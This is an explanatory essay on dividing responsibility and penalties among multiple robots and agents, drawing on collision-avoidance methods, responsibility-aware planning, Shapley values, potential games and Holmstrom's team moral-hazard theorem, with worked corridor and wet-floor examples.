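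For example, suppose two robots are heading straight towards each other and will meet in four seconds. They need another 0.4 metres of sideways room to pass, so they have to move apart sideways at 0.1 metres per second. Each assumes that the other will go straight on and moves aside at 0.1 metres per second, so together they make twice the necessary correction. At the next step, each detects that the other is already moving aside fast enough to avoid a collision, so it returns to its straight path. Because both do this, they are back on a collision course.

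In the 2008 method, each robot instead takes the average of its current velocity and one outside the velocity obstacle. Each then moves aside at 0.05 metres per second. The other robot's half of the correction wouldn't be enough to prevent a collision, so neither can return to its straight path, and the swaying stops. The two halves add up only if the robots choose to pass on the same side of each other. The method also allows unequal shares, as long as they sum to one.

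*Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance* (2011), by van den Berg, Stephen Guy and colleagues, turns this into a condition that a robot can apply to many neighbours at once. For robots A and B on a collision course, let $u$ be the smallest change in their relative velocity that would keep them from colliding within a set time, and let $n$ be a direction of length 1 along $u$. If A's velocity is $v_A$, it may choose only a new velocity $v$ for which

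$$\big(v - (v_A + \tfrac{1}{2}u)\big)\cdot n \ge 0$$

In other words, A has to make at least half of the change. B has the same condition with $u$ and $n$ reversed. If $\Delta v_A$ and $\Delta v_B$ are the changes that the two robots make, adding their conditions gives

$$(\Delta v_A - \Delta v_B)\cdot n \ge |u|$$

so the two duties cover the task. A wall can't move out of the way, so a robot approaching one has to make the whole change itself.

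A person in a corridor hasn't agreed to make half the correction, and if she is looking at her phone while the robot makes only half, they may collide. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, by Ryan Cosner and colleagues (2023), therefore estimates the shares from real driving data. It uses a control barrier function, a score that stays positive while the vehicles are safe and must not fall too fast as it approaches zero. Both vehicles' actions affect how fast the score falls, so they can divide the necessary correction between them, and the division can depend on the situation. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, by Isaac Remy, David Fridovich-Keil and Karen Leung (2024), also learns the shares from data. It treats responsibility as an agent's willingness to depart from what it wanted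 to do in order to keep an interaction safe.

Learned shares show what people usually do, which may not be enough in a particular case. Suppose drivers already in a lane typically make 60% of the correction when another car merges. An automated car that makes the other 40% will be safe with a typical driver, but not with one who makes only 30%. The data may also reflect who has more to lose. Pedestrians often give way to cars because they would be hurt more in a collision, and a car that learned its duties from this behaviour might leave pedestrians to do most of the work of avoiding one. On a rights-based approach, the pedestrians' vulnerability would be a reason to give the car more of the duty.

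### Checking a plan before acting

An agent can also consider possible future blame when it decides what to do. In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) define forward-looking responsibility as an obligation, but their agents try to avoid backward-looking responsibility. An agent is *actively* responsible for an outcome if its plan guaranteed the outcome and the outcome was avoidable. It is *passively* responsible if the outcome occurred and the agent could have prevented it by acting differently while the other agents' actions stayed the same.

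Before acting, the agent checks whether its plan could make it passively responsible. It looks for a possible starting situation, and possible plans for the other agents, in which its own plan leads to the harm but a different plan of its own would have avoided it. It has to know what every agent can do and which starting situations are possible. It doesn't need to know what the others intend, because it considers every plan they could follow. Parker and colleagues show how ordinary planning software could make the check. The software runs two copies of the situation side by side, with the other agents acting identically in both, and looks for a case where only the first copy ends in harm.

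They prove that if every agent's plan passes this check for a shared goal, the agents will achieve the goal unless it is impossible. This holds even if the agents can't communicate and none of them could guarantee success alone. To see why, suppose the agents fail although some other set of plans would have worked. Switch them to those plans one at a time. At some point, one agent's switch turns failure into success. That agent's original plan could therefore have made it passively responsible, so that plan should have failed the check.

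But agents may not have any plan that passes the check. In one of the paper's examples, two cars will collide if they enter a junction at the same time. If the only goal is to avoid a collision, both can pass by waiting forever. If they must also cross within two steps, every plan fails, so the theorem doesn't help. Going immediately could cause a crash that waiting would have avoided. Waiting one step could also cause a crash, if the other car does the same, and going immediately would have avoided it. A car that never goes may miss a chance to cross safely.

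De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues find in *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* that agents often can't avoid this risk, and they introduce a less strict check. (LTLf is a logic for describing finite sequences of events.) They call the usual notion *weak* passive responsibility. An agent has *strong* passive responsibility only if the strategy that would have prevented the harm is also at least as good as the one it used, whatever the environment does. An earlier version, *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024), called this "inexcusable" passive responsibility, because the agent can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know what the environment would do.

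An agent can always avoid strong passive responsibility by using a "best-effort" strategy, meaning one that no other strategy strictly improves on. In the paper's example, a robot must make sure a plant gets water exactly once, but it may rain. The robot fails in dry weather if it never waters the plant, and in rain if it waters once. Neither strategy is better in every case, so the robot has an excuse either way. It has no excuse for watering twice, which always fails.

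The same check gives a different result at the junction.

| Car's plan | Both cross if the other car | Could be weakly responsible | Could be strongly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go at once | waits one step, then goes | yes | no |
| Wait one step, then go | goes at once | yes | no |
| Never go | (impossible) | yes | yes |

Both cars can now pass the check, but they crash if they go at the same time. The agents succeed if they all pass the weak check, but sometimes none of them can. They can all pass the strong check, but doing so doesn't guarantee success.

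Assigning a duty in advance can solve this. Suppose car 2 has a duty to wait one step and then go. If car 1 can count on that, it can go at once without risking weak or strong responsibility. If car 2 can also count on car 1 to go at once, it can wait without either risk, and both cars cross. In De Giacomo and colleagues' framework, such an assumption about others belongs in the "environment specification", which describes what the agent may expect of the world around it.

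The check is only as accurate as that description. If the specification states that it will certainly rain, a robot that only has to make sure the plant gets some water can pass without watering it. If it then doesn't rain, the plant will go dry even though the robot passed. The check can also be very slow for detailed specifications, since in the worst case its running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification.

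### Making an agent keep its duty

An agent can know its duty and still have no reason to perform it. If car 2's reward depends only on how soon it arrives, it may go at once even though it was supposed to wait. This is an objection to replacing penalties with assigned duties, because a duty will change what the agent does only if breaking it lowers the agent's reward.

*Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu, Najib and Oren, 2025) includes such a penalty in each agent's utility. In the simplest version, the utility is the expected reward minus a weighted measure of responsibility, as it is for the cars at the snowy junction. The measure combines active and passive responsibility instead of using a Shapley share. The method then searches for an equilibrium.

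In Mu and colleagues' example, two agents have to catch a ball. They collide if both try, and the ball drops if neither does. When the agents care only about their responsibility for a collision or a drop, the method finds an equilibrium in which agent 1 catches the ball and agent 2 stays back. The reverse would work equally well. Mu and colleagues attribute their result partly to the initial joint plan, in which agent 1 was to catch the ball first. So even with a penalty, the agents need some way to settle who should catch the ball.

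The penalty needed depends on what the duty requires. At the snowy junction, driving on was worth 0.7 to car 1. If its duty is to brake, any penalty above 0.7 for failing to brake is enough. If its duty is to prevent a crash, it is penalized only after a crash, whether or not it braked. With car 2 driving on, braking reduces the probability of a crash from 1 to 0.2, so the penalty must exceed 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. A duty to brake is easier to enforce if someone can see what the car did, while a duty to prevent the crash lets the car look for other ways to do so.

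A designer could avoid penalties by making it impossible for the agent to break its duty. The 2011 collision-avoidance method rules out dangerous velocities before the robots choose, so no penalty is needed. This has a clear advantage where no task reward should outweigh the harm.

The constraint has to be based on a good prediction of each action's outcome, including what the other agents will do. Suppose the designer of the cars at the snowy junction allows a crash probability of at most 0.2. Car 1 can always meet this limit by braking. Car 2 can't meet it on its own, because the probability is 0.6 if it brakes and car 1 drives on. Car 2 therefore has no permitted action if it has to assume the worst about car 1, but it can drive on if it can predict with certainty that car 1 will fulfil its duty to brake, since the probability is then exactly 0.2. The two cars couldn't meet a limit of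 zero even together, because the probability of a crash is 0.12 when both brake.

The collision-avoiding robots can also run out of permitted actions, because in a dense crowd there may be no velocity that satisfies the conditions from all of a robot's neighbours. The 2011 method then chooses the velocity that violates the conditions least, so it has to compare violations much as a penalty would. A common way of training agents to respect a constraint also penalises violations, increasing the penalty until the agent stays within the limit.

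## Four penalties compared on one example

The example below compares what the same robots would do under the penalties described so far. The example is new, and its figures are calculated directly from the definitions, not taken from a published experiment.

Five identical robots choose at the same moment whether to use a corridor. Each robot that uses it gains 0.3 from the shorter route. If four or more enter, they block the corridor for the people who work in the building, which does 1 unit of harm. None of that harm falls on the robots, so the penalty is their only reason to stay out. The total value, the robots' gains minus the harm, is 0.9 with three users, 0.2 with four and 0.5 with five. Three users is best, and five is better than four because the fifth robot gains 0.3 and adds no harm when the corridor is already blocked.

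With four robots inside, the difference reward penalizes each by 1, because any one of them could have kept the corridor open. With five inside, no single robot could have done so, so none is penalized.

Under the Shapley value, the users split the penalty equally, so each is charged 1/4 when there are four users and 1/5 when there are five. Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing Games*, note that the Shapley value and an equal split coincide whenever only the number of users matters. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1 for each of four users, since each is decisive. With five users it is 1/2, since one other robot would have to leave before any given robot became decisive.

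The fourth penalty, based on forward responsibility, divides the harm equally among all five robots, including any that stayed out. Any two robots can keep the corridor open by both staying out, but no robot can do so alone, so all five have the same power and a forward value of 1/5. Baier and colleagues describe a secret ballot with the same structure. Each of $n$ voters has a forward value of $1/n$ and a strategic backward value of $1/n$, whichever way they voted. In the corridor, the causal value gives the same charges as the Shapley value.

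| Penalty | Each user, four inside | The robot outside | Each user, five inside | Sum, four inside | Sum, five inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/4 | 0 | 1/5 | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Equal split among all five | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 | 1 |

Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that blaming agents for their marginal effect can assign too much total blame or very little. In the corridor, the total is either too high or very low, depending on whether a fifth robot enters.

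### Where the robots settle

Suppose three robots are inside and a fourth is deciding whether to join them. Under the difference reward, the fourth would gain 0.3 but incur a penalty of 1, so it stays out. The three inside incur no penalty and have no reason to leave, so three users is an equilibrium. Five users is also an equilibrium, because each of the five gains 0.3 without a penalty and would lose that gain by leaving.

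With Shapley charges, the fourth robot gains 0.3 and is charged 0.25, and the fifth gains 0.3 and is charged 0.2, so both enter. Each robot does better by entering, whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium has all five in the corridor.

The degree of responsibility keeps the fourth robot out, as the difference reward does. It also makes five users unstable, because each would incur a penalty of 0.5 for a gain of 0.3. One robot leaves, the remaining four then incur a penalty of 1 each, and another leaves. The only equilibrium has three users.

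The equal split gives every robot a penalty of 0.2 once the corridor is blocked. The fourth robot enters because its gain exceeds the 0.2 that entering adds to its penalty. The fifth has even more reason to enter, because its penalty is 0.2 whether or not it does, so all five end up inside.

| Penalty | Users at equilibrium | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 3 or 5 | 0.9 or 0.5 |
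| Shapley value | 5 | 0.5 |
| Degree of responsibility | 3 | 0.9 |
| Equal split among all five | 5 | 0.5 |

Only the two penalties whose charges add up to exactly the harm lead solely to the worse outcome. When 1 unit of harm is divided among four robots, each robot's charge is smaller than its gain, even though the fourth robot does 1 unit of harm by entering and gains only 0.3.

The difference reward gives the fourth robot the right penalty, but it can't get the robots out of a corridor that all five have entered. Two would have to leave together, and neither gains anything by leaving first. This is the weakness that led Parfit to judge acts in sets. The degree of responsibility solves the problem by giving a fifth robot a penalty of 0.5 for an entry that does no additional harm. On its own, that penalty is a mistake, since the total value rises from 0.2 to 0.5 when the fifth robot enters.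 It is useful only because it gives each robot a reason to leave, and that reason gets stronger for the others once one has left.

### A harm that one robot is enough to cause

Now suppose that one robot crossing a wet floor is enough to ruin it. Two robots can each gain 0.4 by crossing, and the ruined floor counts as 1 unit of harm. The total value is −0.6 if one robot crosses and −0.2 if both do, so the best outcome is for both to stay off the floor.

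Under the difference reward, a robot that crosses alone receives a penalty of 1 and would do better to stay off. If both cross, the harm would occur even if one of them stayed off, so neither is penalized. Each keeps its 0.4, and neither would gain by turning back. Both staying off is also an equilibrium, but the penalty does not move the robots from the bad outcome to the good one.

Under both the Shapley value and the degree of responsibility, a robot that crosses alone gets a penalty of 1, and if both cross, each gets 1/2. Either penalty is more than the 0.4 gained by crossing, so a robot does better to stay off whatever the other does. Making the penalties add up to the full harm helps here, because the robots can't jointly avoid being penalized for it.

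But penalties that add up to the harm aren't enough to keep the robots off the floor. The equal split also gives each robot a penalty of 1/2 when the floor is ruined, and it still allows both to cross. If A crosses, B is penalized 1/2 even if it stays off, so B does better by crossing and gaining 0.4. The same is true for A if B crosses. The Shapley value keeps the robots off because its penalties add up to the harm and it gives no penalty to a robot that has done nothing, so a robot can avoid its whole share by staying off.

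### What the robots jointly maximise

Each robot considers only its own gain and penalty, but in these examples the group behaves as if it were trying to increase a single number, which game theorists call a potential. When one robot changes its choice, the potential changes by exactly as much as that robot's payoff. A robot that increases its payoff therefore raises the potential, and the robots are at an equilibrium when no robot can raise it by changing only its own choice. Comparing the potential with the true total value shows what a penalty encourages the group to do.

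For the difference reward, the potential is the true total value. If a fourth robot enters the corridor, its own payoff falls by 0.7 and so does the total, from 0.9 to 0.2. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues point out that the best outcome is therefore always an equilibrium under this rule. Five users is also an equilibrium because the total is higher with five than with four.

The equal split also has a simple potential, the gains minus one-fifth of the harm. A penalty of one-fifth of the harm gives a robot the same incentives as one-fifth of the difference reward, because the two differ only by an amount the robot can't affect. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) calls games that differ only in this way strategically equivalent. At one-fifth strength, the difference reward is too weak to keep the fourth robot out.

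The Shapley value needs an extra step, because the agents' own contributions to a harm usually don't add up to it. In *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, Mas-Colell and Hart (1989) proved that there is exactly one way to replace each group's harm with another number so that the members' contributions to the new number add up to the actual harm. They also proved that each member's contribution to this number is its Shapley value. *Random partitions, potential, value, and externalities* calls the new number a "one-number summary" of the game.

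Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, gives a formula that builds the number up from smaller groups. For a group $S$ of robots inside the corridor, with harm $H(S)$, it is

$$P(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\Big[H(S) + \sum_{i \in S} P(S \setminus \{i\})\Big]$$

Three or fewer robots do no harm, so $P$ is 0 for them. For four robots, $P$ is (1 + 0)/4 = 0.25. For five, $P$ is (1 + 5 × 0.25)/5 = 0.45. The fifth robot's contribution is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.2, which is its Shapley share.

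Under Shapley charges, the potential is the robots' gains minus these numbers, which is 1.2 − 0.25 = 0.95 with four users and 1.5 − 0.45 = 1.05 with five. For the degree of responsibility, we can find the potential by having the robots enter one at a time, adding each robot's gain and subtracting its charge as it enters. The potential falls by 0.7 when the fourth robot enters and by another 0.2 when the fifth does.

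| Users | True total, and potential under the difference reward | Potential, Shapley value | Potential, degree of responsibility | Potential, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | 1.30 |

With Shapley charges, the robots act as if blocking the corridor with five users did only 0.45 units of harm. On the wet floor, the total charge is too high instead. The first robot is charged 1 and the second 1/2, so they act as if crossing together did 1.5 units of harm.

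| Robots crossing the wet floor | True total, and potential under the difference reward | Potential, Shapley value or degree | Potential, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.3 |

More generally, suppose that a harm of 1 occurs once $t$ agents take part. With $m$ participants, the Shapley potential counts that harm as

$$\frac{1}{t} + \frac{1}{t+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$$

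This sum is low when the harm needs many agents and few take part beyond the minimum, and high when one agent is enough and others join in. If a harm needs four agents, the sum doesn't exceed 1 until ten agents take part. The Shapley value therefore deters too little in the corridor. It over-counts on the wet floor, which happens to remove the bad equilibrium.

Ui (2000), in *A Shapley value representation of potential games*, proved more generally that a game has a potential if and only if the players' payoffs are the Shapley values of a suitable family of cooperative games, one for each combination of choices. Even the difference reward is therefore a Shapley division. In the corridor, it divides an imaginary harm of 4 when four robots enter and of 0 when five do. The degree of responsibility divides imaginary harms of 4 and 2.5 in the same two cases. All three rules treat the users alike,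 but they lead to different behaviour because they divide different totals.

Using Shapley values does not always guarantee a potential. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that splits a fixed budget among contributors, each of whom decides whether taking part is worth the cost. It considers cases where a newcomer adds less value the more contributors there already are. If the platform pays in proportion to Shapley values, there may be no equilibrium in which everyone makes a definite choice. If it pays in proportion to marginal contributions, there always is one, as long as each contributor's cost is below the budget. The Shapley rule can fail because the platform rescales the values to fit the budget each time the set of contributors changes. Although the paper is about payments, a designer who rescaled Shapley penalties to a fixed total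 could have the same problem.

### Three users or five

The difference reward does not determine whether the robots end up with three users or five. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* notes that many learning algorithms lead agents to the choices with the highest potential. In the corridor, those choices result in three users.

This can happen through occasional mistakes. Suppose the robots usually choose whatever is best for them but sometimes try something else, and that mistakes are rarer when they leave a robot much worse off. To get from five users to three, one robot has to leave by mistake and lose 0.3, after which another gains by leaving. To get from three to five, one robot has to enter by mistake and lose 0.7. The robots will therefore leave the bad equilibrium more readily than the good one, and in the long run they will spend most of their time with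 three users.

The same reasoning counts against the equal split on the wet floor. The robots are in equilibrium when both stay off, but a robot that crosses by mistake loses only 0.1, and the other then gains 0.4 by crossing too. Once both are crossing, a robot that turns back loses 0.4. Robots that make occasional mistakes will usually end up crossing together.

Learning agents don't always settle at the equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues prove that standard learning rules can become chaotic in congestion games with very large populations, and average outcomes can then be far worse than at the equilibrium. A simple version of this problem can occur in the corridor if every robot looks at how many others entered yesterday and chooses what would have been best for it then. If nobody entered yesterday, all five enter today. Under the degree of responsibility, each then receives a penalty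 of 0.5 for a gain of 0.3, so all five stay out tomorrow and enter again the day after. The total value alternates between 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.25, although the only equilibrium of this kind is worth 0.9. With any of the other three penalties, all five robots would enter on the first day and keep entering, for a total value of 0.5 every day.

The cycle disappears if only one robot reconsiders at a time. If the corridor starts empty, robots then enter until it holds three, under both the degree of responsibility and the difference reward. So a designer who uses either penalty also has to think about how the robots learn and where they start.

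There are also equilibria in which the robots choose at random whether to enter. In one of these under the difference reward, each robot enters with probability 0.55, and the average total value is 0.57. Identical robots might end up in this equilibrium if they have no way to settle which three should enter.

### Different gains and heavier penalties

The ranking of the four penalties also depends on how much the robots gain. If each user gains more than 0.5, the best outcome is for all five to enter, because their total gain minus the harm is more than three users could gain without causing the harm. At a gain of 0.6, for example, five users have a net gain of 2, compared with 1.8 for three.

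| Gain per user | Best number of users | Difference reward | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 3 | 3 or 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 or 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.25 | 3 | 3 or 5 | 3 or 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 3 | 3 or 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 5 | 3 or 5 | 5 | 3 or 5 | 5 |
| above 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The Shapley value gives the right answer when the gain is very small or above 0.5. Above 0.5, it does better than the degree of responsibility, which allows two equilibria there. It fails in a middle range, which includes 0.3, where the gain outweighs a share of the harm but does not justify the full harm.

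A defender of fair shares could again propose a heavier weight. Multiplying the Shapley charges by 2.5 raises each user's charge to 0.625 with four users in the corridor and 0.5 with five. At any gain below 0.5, the only equilibrium has three users. Above 0.625, the only equilibrium has five, and between 0.5 and 0.625 both equilibria are possible. This is better than any of the four original penalties. The trouble in the corridor therefore comes from limiting the total charge to the harm, not from dividing it equally among the users. The heavier penalty exceeds that limit, since five users would be charged a total of 2.5 for 1 unit of harm.

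The right weight depends on the kind of harm, though. On the wet floor, the same multiplier would penalize each robot by 1.25 if both crossed. They would stay off whenever they gained less than that, although crossing together is worthwhile once each gains more than 0.5. A heavier weight is also less effective with the equal split. A weight above 1.5 keeps a fourth robot out of the corridor, but no weight can make the five-user outcome unstable, because a robot that leaves a blocked corridor still receives the same penalty.

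### People, unequal robots and gradual harm

The first example works like the second if three people walk through the corridor at the same time every day and count towards the limit of four, while only two robots are deciding whether to enter. Either robot alone is then enough to block the corridor, just as either alone was enough to ruin the floor. If each robot gains 0.3 by entering, both should stay out.

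Shapley charges keep the robots out only if the designer treats the people's conduct as given and divides the harm between the robots alone. A robot is then charged 1 for entering by itself and 1/2 for entering with the other. If the people also take a share, a robot that enters is charged 1/4 or 1/5, and both robots enter. An inquiry might reasonably count everyone who was in the corridor, but the people don't receive the penalty, so their shares weaken the robots' incentive to stay out without changing anyone else's incentives. The difference reward doesn't require this choice, although it still allows both robots to enter together.

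With four people in the corridor, it is blocked whatever the robot does, so the robot might as well enter and gain 0.3. But if the designer's model allows that one of the people could have stayed out, the robot's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and the resulting penalty keeps it out for no benefit. Penalizing redundant harm only helps if the other contributors will also respond.

The robots may also gain different amounts. Suppose one of the five gains 0.9 and the others still gain 0.3 each. The best outcome is for that robot to enter with two others, for a total value of 1.5. Under the difference reward or the degree of responsibility, any three robots can form an equilibrium, including three that gain 0.3 each, for a total of only 0.9. Shapley charges bring all five into the corridor, for a total of 1.1, so they can now do better than the degree of responsibility.

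Some of the difficulty comes from the sudden threshold. Suppose instead that every pair of robots in the corridor causes a delay that does 0.12 units of harm. Three users still give the highest total value, 0.54, compared with 0.48 for four and 0.30 for five. Under the difference reward, a robot's penalty is 0.12 for each other robot inside. A third robot enters because its penalty is 0.24, and a fourth stays out because its penalty would be 0.36. Five users is no longer an equilibrium, since a robot that leaves always prevents some delay. The degree of responsibility gives the same penalties if the designer treats each delay as a separate event. The Shapley value halves these penalties, so all five robots enter.

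All of these charges assume that the designer knows who was in the corridor. If a sensor reports five users when there were four, each user's difference reward drops from 1 to 0, and the total from 4 to 0. The same error changes a Shapley charge only from 0.25 to 0.2. The difference reward may therefore be hard to apply with unreliable records near a threshold, where it matters most.

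## Whether the penalties must add up to the harm

The two penalties that added up to exactly the harm led all five robots to block the corridor, but one of them kept the robots off the wet floor. Requiring penalties to add up to the harm can therefore help or hurt. Economists met this problem earlier, when they asked how a team should share what it produces.

Suppose four agents always split the penalty for any harm equally. One of them can take a step that earns it 3 and adds 10 units of harm. Its own penalty rises by only 2.5, so it takes the step, even though the harm exceeds the gain by 7. If all four can take such a step, they all do. The total harm is then 40, each agent gains 3 but is penalized 10, and each ends up 7 worse off than if none had taken the step.

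Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that in his setting no sharing rule makes every agent choose the best effort if the agents share exactly what the team produces and the shares depend only on the total. A designer might find a better rule than an equal split, but under these conditions it would still fall short of the best result.

### Why an exact division fails

In Holmstrom's model, several agents each choose how hard to work. Agent $i$'s effort $a_i$ costs it $v_i(a_i)$, and together the efforts produce an output $x$. Nobody can observe the individual efforts, so each agent's pay $s_i(x)$ can depend only on the output. The sum condition, which economists call budget balance, is

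$$\sum_i s_i(x) = x \quad \text{for every } x$$

The best efforts are those that maximise the output minus everyone's costs. At that point, a little more effort from any agent would raise that agent's costs by as much as it raises the output.

If pay varies smoothly with output, the theorem can be proved in a few lines. An agent will choose the best level of effort only if it receives everything its last bit of effort adds, so its pay must rise by 1 when output rises by 1. This must hold for every agent, so with four agents total pay would have to rise by 4, but under budget balance it can rise by only 1.

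Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, calls this argument a "fake proof" because the designer need not use a smooth rule and could cut pay sharply as soon as output fell short of the target. Border's lecture notes fill in the details of a proof that also covers such rules. Suppose output falls short by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Any one agent could have caused this by working slightly less, saving itself about $\varepsilon$ in effort. Since nobody knows which agent it was, the rule must deter all of them by cutting each agent's pay by at least what that agent would have saved. With $n$ agents, the cuts must total about $n\varepsilon$. But under budget balance, total pay can fall only by the $\varepsilon$ missing from output.

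The remedy is to give up budget balance. In Border's version, the designer promises each agent a fixed amount that more than covers the cost of its best effort, and the promises add up to less than the best output. The agents receive these amounts if output reaches the target and nothing if it doesn't, so an agent that slacks off loses all its pay. For the four agents with a harmful step, the corresponding rule charges each agent for the whole harm. An agent that took the step would gain 3 and be charged 10, so none would take it. If one did, the charges would add up to 40 for a harm of 10.

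A human team has trouble keeping to such a rule. According to Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, once output has fallen short, all the members would like to abandon the contract and share what there is. To bind themselves, they need an outsider who receives the forfeited output and so will object to renegotiation. Holmstrom concluded that this gives firms with partly separate owners an advantage over partnerships, which distribute everything among the people who do the work. Rasmusen points out that the outsider profits when the team fails, which creates a new problem.

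Neither difficulty arises for a designer who trains robots. The penalty is a number in a computation, so subtracting 40 for a harm of 10 takes nothing from anybody, and no outsider has to collect it. A robot also can't renegotiate its reward function after the fact. The theorem's main practical lesson for training is therefore that the designer has little reason to require that penalties add up to the harm.

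Breaking the balance doesn't guarantee the best efforts. Under Border's rule, they are an equilibrium, but not necessarily the only one. An agent that expects the others to do too little can keep its pay only by working hard enough to make up the shortfall. If that much effort isn't worth the pay, it may as well stop working too. The difference reward had the same weakness when five robots were already in the corridor.

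### Exceptions to Holmstrom's theorem

The theorem assumes that agents care only about their average payoff. Rasmusen showed that a balanced rule can work if the agents dislike risk enough, or if the rule can take enough from them. In the example of the harmful step, the designer could respond to a harm of 10 by picking one of the four agents at random, charging it 100, and paying the other three 30 each. The net charge is 10, as the sum condition requires. An agent that dislikes risk enough won't accept a one-in-four chance of losing 100 to gain 3.

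Rasmusen calls this a scapegoat contract. He compares it with a "massacre" contract, which penalizes every agent except one chosen at random. Here the designer could charge three agents 100 each and pay the fourth 290. He proves that if any balanced contract can bring about the best efforts, the massacre contract can too, because it is the riskiest gamble with a given average.

Neither contract would work on an ordinary reinforcement learner, which maximises its expected reward. Both contracts leave the expected charge at 2.5, so the agent would still take the step. The designer would first have to make the agent risk-averse, and raising the penalty would probably be easier.

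A more useful exception concerns what the designer can observe. *Joint Production in Teams* considers a team whose output has $m$ separate dimensions, with agent $i$ choosing $a(i)$ numbers instead of a single effort. A rule that balances the budget, limits how much any agent can lose and achieves the best result exists in almost all such cases if

$$\frac{\sum_i a(i)}{n-1} < m$$

and in general doesn't exist otherwise. With a single measure of output, the condition always fails, as Holmstrom's theorem would lead one to expect. But if four agents choose one number each, the left side is 4/3, and two measures are enough. Slacking by different agents then tends to leave different traces, so the designer need not punish everybody for each shortfall.

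Often a designer can see exactly what each agent did. If the logs record which agent took the harmful step, the designer can charge that agent 10 and the others nothing. The charges then add up to the harm, and the agent no longer gains from the step. Shapley charges also assign the full harm to a robot that crosses the wet floor alone. So Holmstrom's theorem gives no reason to reject the sum condition when a single, identifiable agent causes the harm. The case is harder when the harm depends on what several agents did, even if the designer knows everything about their conduct.

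### When an improvement brings more blame

Triantafyllou and colleagues examine that case. They write $J(\pi)$ for the total reward a team can expect from a joint policy $\pi$. The amount of blame to assign is the difference between the best achievable $J$ and the team's actual $J$. They define $\Delta_S$ as the improvement that a group of agents $S$ could have made by changing its own policies while the other agents kept theirs.

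They want blame to satisfy what they call performance monotonicity. If an agent switches to a policy that makes the joint result equal or better, while the others' policies stay fixed, its blame must not go up. This requirement is modest because it restricts only the direction in which blame moves, not the amount. Yet they prove that no method can satisfy it together with efficiency, symmetry and the null-player property (which they call invariance).

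The proof uses a game with two agents, each of which chooses 0, 1 or 2 once. The team's reward is:

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses 0** | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 2** | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Suppose both agents choose 0. The team gets 0 but could have had 2, so by efficiency there are 2 units of blame to assign. Either agent could have secured the full 2 for the team by choosing 2 instead, without any change by the other. Their positions are the same, so by symmetry each gets 1 unit of blame.

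If agent 1 now switches from 0 to 1 while agent 2 stays at 0, the reward rises to 0.9 and the shortfall shrinks to 1.1. Agent 2 can no longer affect the result, because the whole middle row is 0.9. Agent 1 can also recover the full 1.1 alone, so agent 2 would add nothing to an improvement by both. By the null-player property, agent 2's blame is 0, and by efficiency agent 1 must take all 1.1. Agent 1's blame has therefore risen from 1 to 1.1, even though its switch improved the team's result by 0.9.

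Agent 1 would do better here by choosing 2, which would give the team 2 and leave nobody with any blame. An agent that compared all its options would find this choice, though one that learns by small steps could get stuck at 0. If we remove this third option and keep agent 2 at 0, even an agent that compares all its options can go wrong. Agent 1's best choice is now 1, which gives it a Shapley blame of 0.55, because only a change by both agents would help and they split what remains. Its blame is only 0.45 if it chooses 0, because agent 2 could then have put everything right alone and takes most of the blame. An agent that minimised its Shapley blame would therefore choose 0 and leave the team with 0 instead of 0.9.

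No method can have all four properties. The Shapley value has the first three but lacks performance monotonicity. An equal split of the shortfall among all the agents adds up to the whole, treats like agents alike and never blames an agent more for improving, but it blames agents that could have done nothing to reduce the shortfall. A method that Triantafyllou and colleagues call marginal contribution has the other three properties, but its blame need not add up to the shortfall. It assigns each agent blame equal to $\Delta_i$, the improvement the agent could have made alone. This is a difference reward whose baseline is the agent's own best policy and, like any difference reward, it gives the agent the same incentives as the team's whole reward would.

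Performance monotonicity isn't enough for good incentives, because a charge can move in the right direction and still be too small, as it is under the equal split. Holmstrom's impossibility result is about the size of the charge when the designer sees only the total. The impossibility result by Triantafyllou and colleagues complements it by addressing the direction of the charge when the designer sees everything.

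### A compromise between the two aims

Triantafyllou and colleagues don't simply recommend marginal contribution, since it may assign far too much blame or none at all. They propose a new method, average participation. Take every possible group of agents except the empty one, find the improvement $\Delta_S$ that the group could have made, and divide it equally among those members that matter. A member matters, or is "pivotal", if it could add something to the improvement by at least one group. Each agent's blame is the average of what it receives over all the groups:

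$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^n - 1} \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{\Delta_S}{\text{number of pivotal agents in } S}$$

for a pivotal agent, and 0 for any other.

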